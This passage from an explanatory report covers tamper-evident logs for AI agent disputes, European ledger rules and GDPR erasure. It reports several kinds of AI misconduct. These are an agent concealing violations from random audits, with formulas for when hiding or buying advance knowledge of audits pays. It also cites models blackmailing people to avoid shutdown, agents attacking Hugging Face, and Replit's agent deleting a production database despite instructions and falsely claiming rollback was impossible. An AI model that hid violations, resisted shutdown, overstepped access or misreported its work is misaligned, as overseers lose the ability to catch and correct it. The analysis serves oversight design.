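An earlier draft went further, according to slides from BIT4ID, a digital identity company, with a presumption of the "uniqueness and authenticity" of the data and of the accuracy of their date and time. Authenticity most likely meant that the data came from their stated source, though a court might have read the word more broadly. The adopted article mentions neither authenticity nor the accuracy of the date and time, so it covers the sequence of two entries but not the hour at which A wrote one of them. Qualified time stamps, an older service under eIDAS, carry a presumption about date and time.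 Before the ledger rules existed, Sorge and Leicht (2022) argued that time stamps and blockchains are interchangeable to some extent. The firms could use both by putting a qualified time stamp on each day's root.

Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024) requires one or more qualified trust service providers, which are officially approved companies, to create and manage a qualified ledger. The firms' log won't qualify unless they hand it to such a provider, and Ethereum, where anyone can run a node, seems unlikely to qualify. Courts still can't reject a ledger solely because it is electronic or not qualified, so the firms could submit their log as evidence, but they might need an expert to explain why three matching votes are enough.

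A qualified ledger must also establish the origin of its records, and the European technical specification *Policy and security requirements on trust services on electronic ledgers* (CEN, 2026) repeats this requirement. A record's origin is whoever submitted it, so establishing the origin doesn't show that the record is true. The record "Ordered 50" is false even though its origin, A's harness, is clear.

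### Permanent records and the duty to erase

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a firm no longer needs it. Suppose A's manager leaves the company and asks A to erase an approval that contains the manager's name. If A removes the entry from the hash chain, the next entry refers to a digest that nobody can recompute. B, C and D would also have to remove their copies. If A had written the name to a public blockchain, nobody could remove it.

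One exception to the right lets A keep data that it needs to make or defend a legal claim, so A can keep the approval while its dispute with B continues. This exception may not justify keeping every approval for thirty years.

Sharif's format reduces the problem by logging digests of inputs and outputs and storing the text elsewhere. It also allows tombstones, which replace a deleted record's content while preserving the chain. A verifier then has to accept the old digest without recomputing it.

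Even then, someone could guess a short text from its digest. This is bad for privacy but could help D. If A had deleted the order's arguments, D could hash the versions with 50 and 500 and see which one matched. If A had hashed the arguments with a random string and deleted the string too, D couldn't check the quantity. The firms can avoid much of this conflict by putting personal data and order quantities in separate entries, so that they can erase a name without losing the quantity.

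### When more auditing leads to better concealment

D can't check every order, so it might audit a random sample. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to study how an agent responds to such audits if it can hide what it did. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much to conceal, for instance by rewriting a command history. It knows the odds of an audit and does whatever scores best under its objective. The provider that trains the agent commits to a random audit scheme and writes the objective, including the size of the penalties.

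Let $G$ be what the agent gains from a violation and $S$ the penalty. Let $a$ be the probability of an audit, $k$ the cost of a method of concealment, and $d$ the probability that an audit finds the violation despite that method. The violation is then worth

$$G - k - a\,d\,S.$$

To deter the agent, this must not be positive for any method, including no concealment at all. If every method leaves some chance of detection, that requires

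$$a \ge \frac{1}{S}\,\max\frac{G-k}{d}.$$

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of more frequent audits. Suppose the penalty is 50 points and an audit always finds a violation that isn't hidden. Hiding the violation subtracts 2 points and lowers the chance that an audit finds it to one in five.

| Agent's gain from the violation | Audits of 4% of runs | Audits of 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
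| 2.5 points | Violates openly, caught 4% of the time | Behaves |
| 10 points | Violates openly, caught 4% of the time | Hides the violation, caught 2% of the time |

More auditing deters the first agent, but the second starts to hide its violations and gets caught half as often. D would see detected violations fall sharply and could easily overestimate the improvement.

D would have to audit 80% of runs to deter the second agent as well. If the provider raised the penalty to 4,000 points, auditing 1% would be enough. Fines for people are limited by what they can pay, but a provider can set any penalty in a training objective. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

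#### What records the agent can't erase change

If the agent can erase all the evidence for less than it gains, $d$ is zero and no penalty or audit rate will deter it. A record outside the agent's reach prevents this. Suppose B, C and D each receive a copy of every tool call as A's harness dispatches it, and an audit of those copies always finds the violation. Trying to hide a violation then gains the agent nothing, and auditing 20% of runs deters the second agent with the original 50-point penalty.

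A server the agent can't write to would be enough for this, without a blockchain. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades evidence by the strongest opponent it withstands. A log under the provider's control withstands only the agent, while a log whose roots outsiders have witnessed also withstands later tampering by the provider. Anchoring therefore matters when D also suspects the operator. Neither kind of log helps if the agent can act through a route nobody records.

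Advance knowledge of audits is a separate problem. If the agent can give up $m$ points to learn whether D will audit a run, it can violate only in runs that D won't audit. That is worth $(1-a)G - m$, so D has to audit at least a share $1 - m/G$ of runs to deter this. With $G = 10$ and $m = 1$, that share is 90%, however large the penalty. D can avoid the problem by choosing its sample at random only after the entries are final.

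A durable record doesn't deter violations by itself, as OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Gans and Holden find that the evidence of the main violation withstood the agents' attempts to alter it but hadn't deterred them. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed, and stopping earned nothing. The agents expected disqualification at worst, so they expected to lose only credit that they were unlikely to earn honestly. Credit for stopping would have made the violation less attractive.

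The model is a theory about agents that weigh payoffs, and Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that it doesn't prove deployed agents behave this way. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* offers some support. It used a scenario where models tend to blackmail people who are about to shut them down, and varied the audit probability stated in the instructions from 0 to 95%. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points across three models. This fits the prediction about deterrence but isn't evidence that the remaining violations become better hidden. Kolt (2026), who applies agency law to AI agents, is more doubtful and argues that incentives and monitoring might not work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

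The model also only partly fits the firms' dispute, because the party hiding something may be A itself, whose objective nobody writes. But Gans and Holden note that the mechanisms apply to people too. The calculation of A's deposit used a fixed chance of catching a lie. If a larger deposit leads A to hide its lies better, that chance falls and even the larger deposit may be too small.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

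In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose platform also hosted the application and its data. Lemkin reported on X that the agent had deleted the production database, although he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent wrote to him that it had panicked when it saw empty query results. It said it had deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It also told him that a rollback was impossible, but he later found that a rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

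Suppose Replit had kept a log of Lemkin's messages and the agent's tool calls and anchored it every few minutes:

| Question | What the log would have settled |
|---|---|
| Did Lemkin's instruction come before the deletion? | Their order, if Replit had logged both as they happened |
| Did the agent issue the command? | That Replit recorded the command at the time, though Replit also controlled the recorder |
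| How many records did the deletion remove? | Nothing, unless the database had logged its own count, because the published figures came from the agent |
| Could anyone restore the data? | Nothing, and Lemkin found out by trying |
| Had the agent "panicked"? | Only that the agent wrote this |
| Who should bear the loss? | Part of the facts, but the answer also depends on the contract and on who gave the agent access |

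An anchor would have added little in this case because Replit admitted the deletion. It would have mattered if Replit had denied the deletion or claimed that Lemkin had permitted it just beforehand. An anchored log would also have preserved the false statement about the rollback without correcting it.

Much of the argument about responsibility concerns access. The agent was doing development work but could change live data, and Masad announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to describing OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack as "going rogue", because it obscures the company's responsibility for the conditions that made the attack possible. Saying that the agent "panicked" has the same effect in the Replit case. To decide who was responsible, an investigator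 would need a record of who gave the agent write access to the production database, and when.
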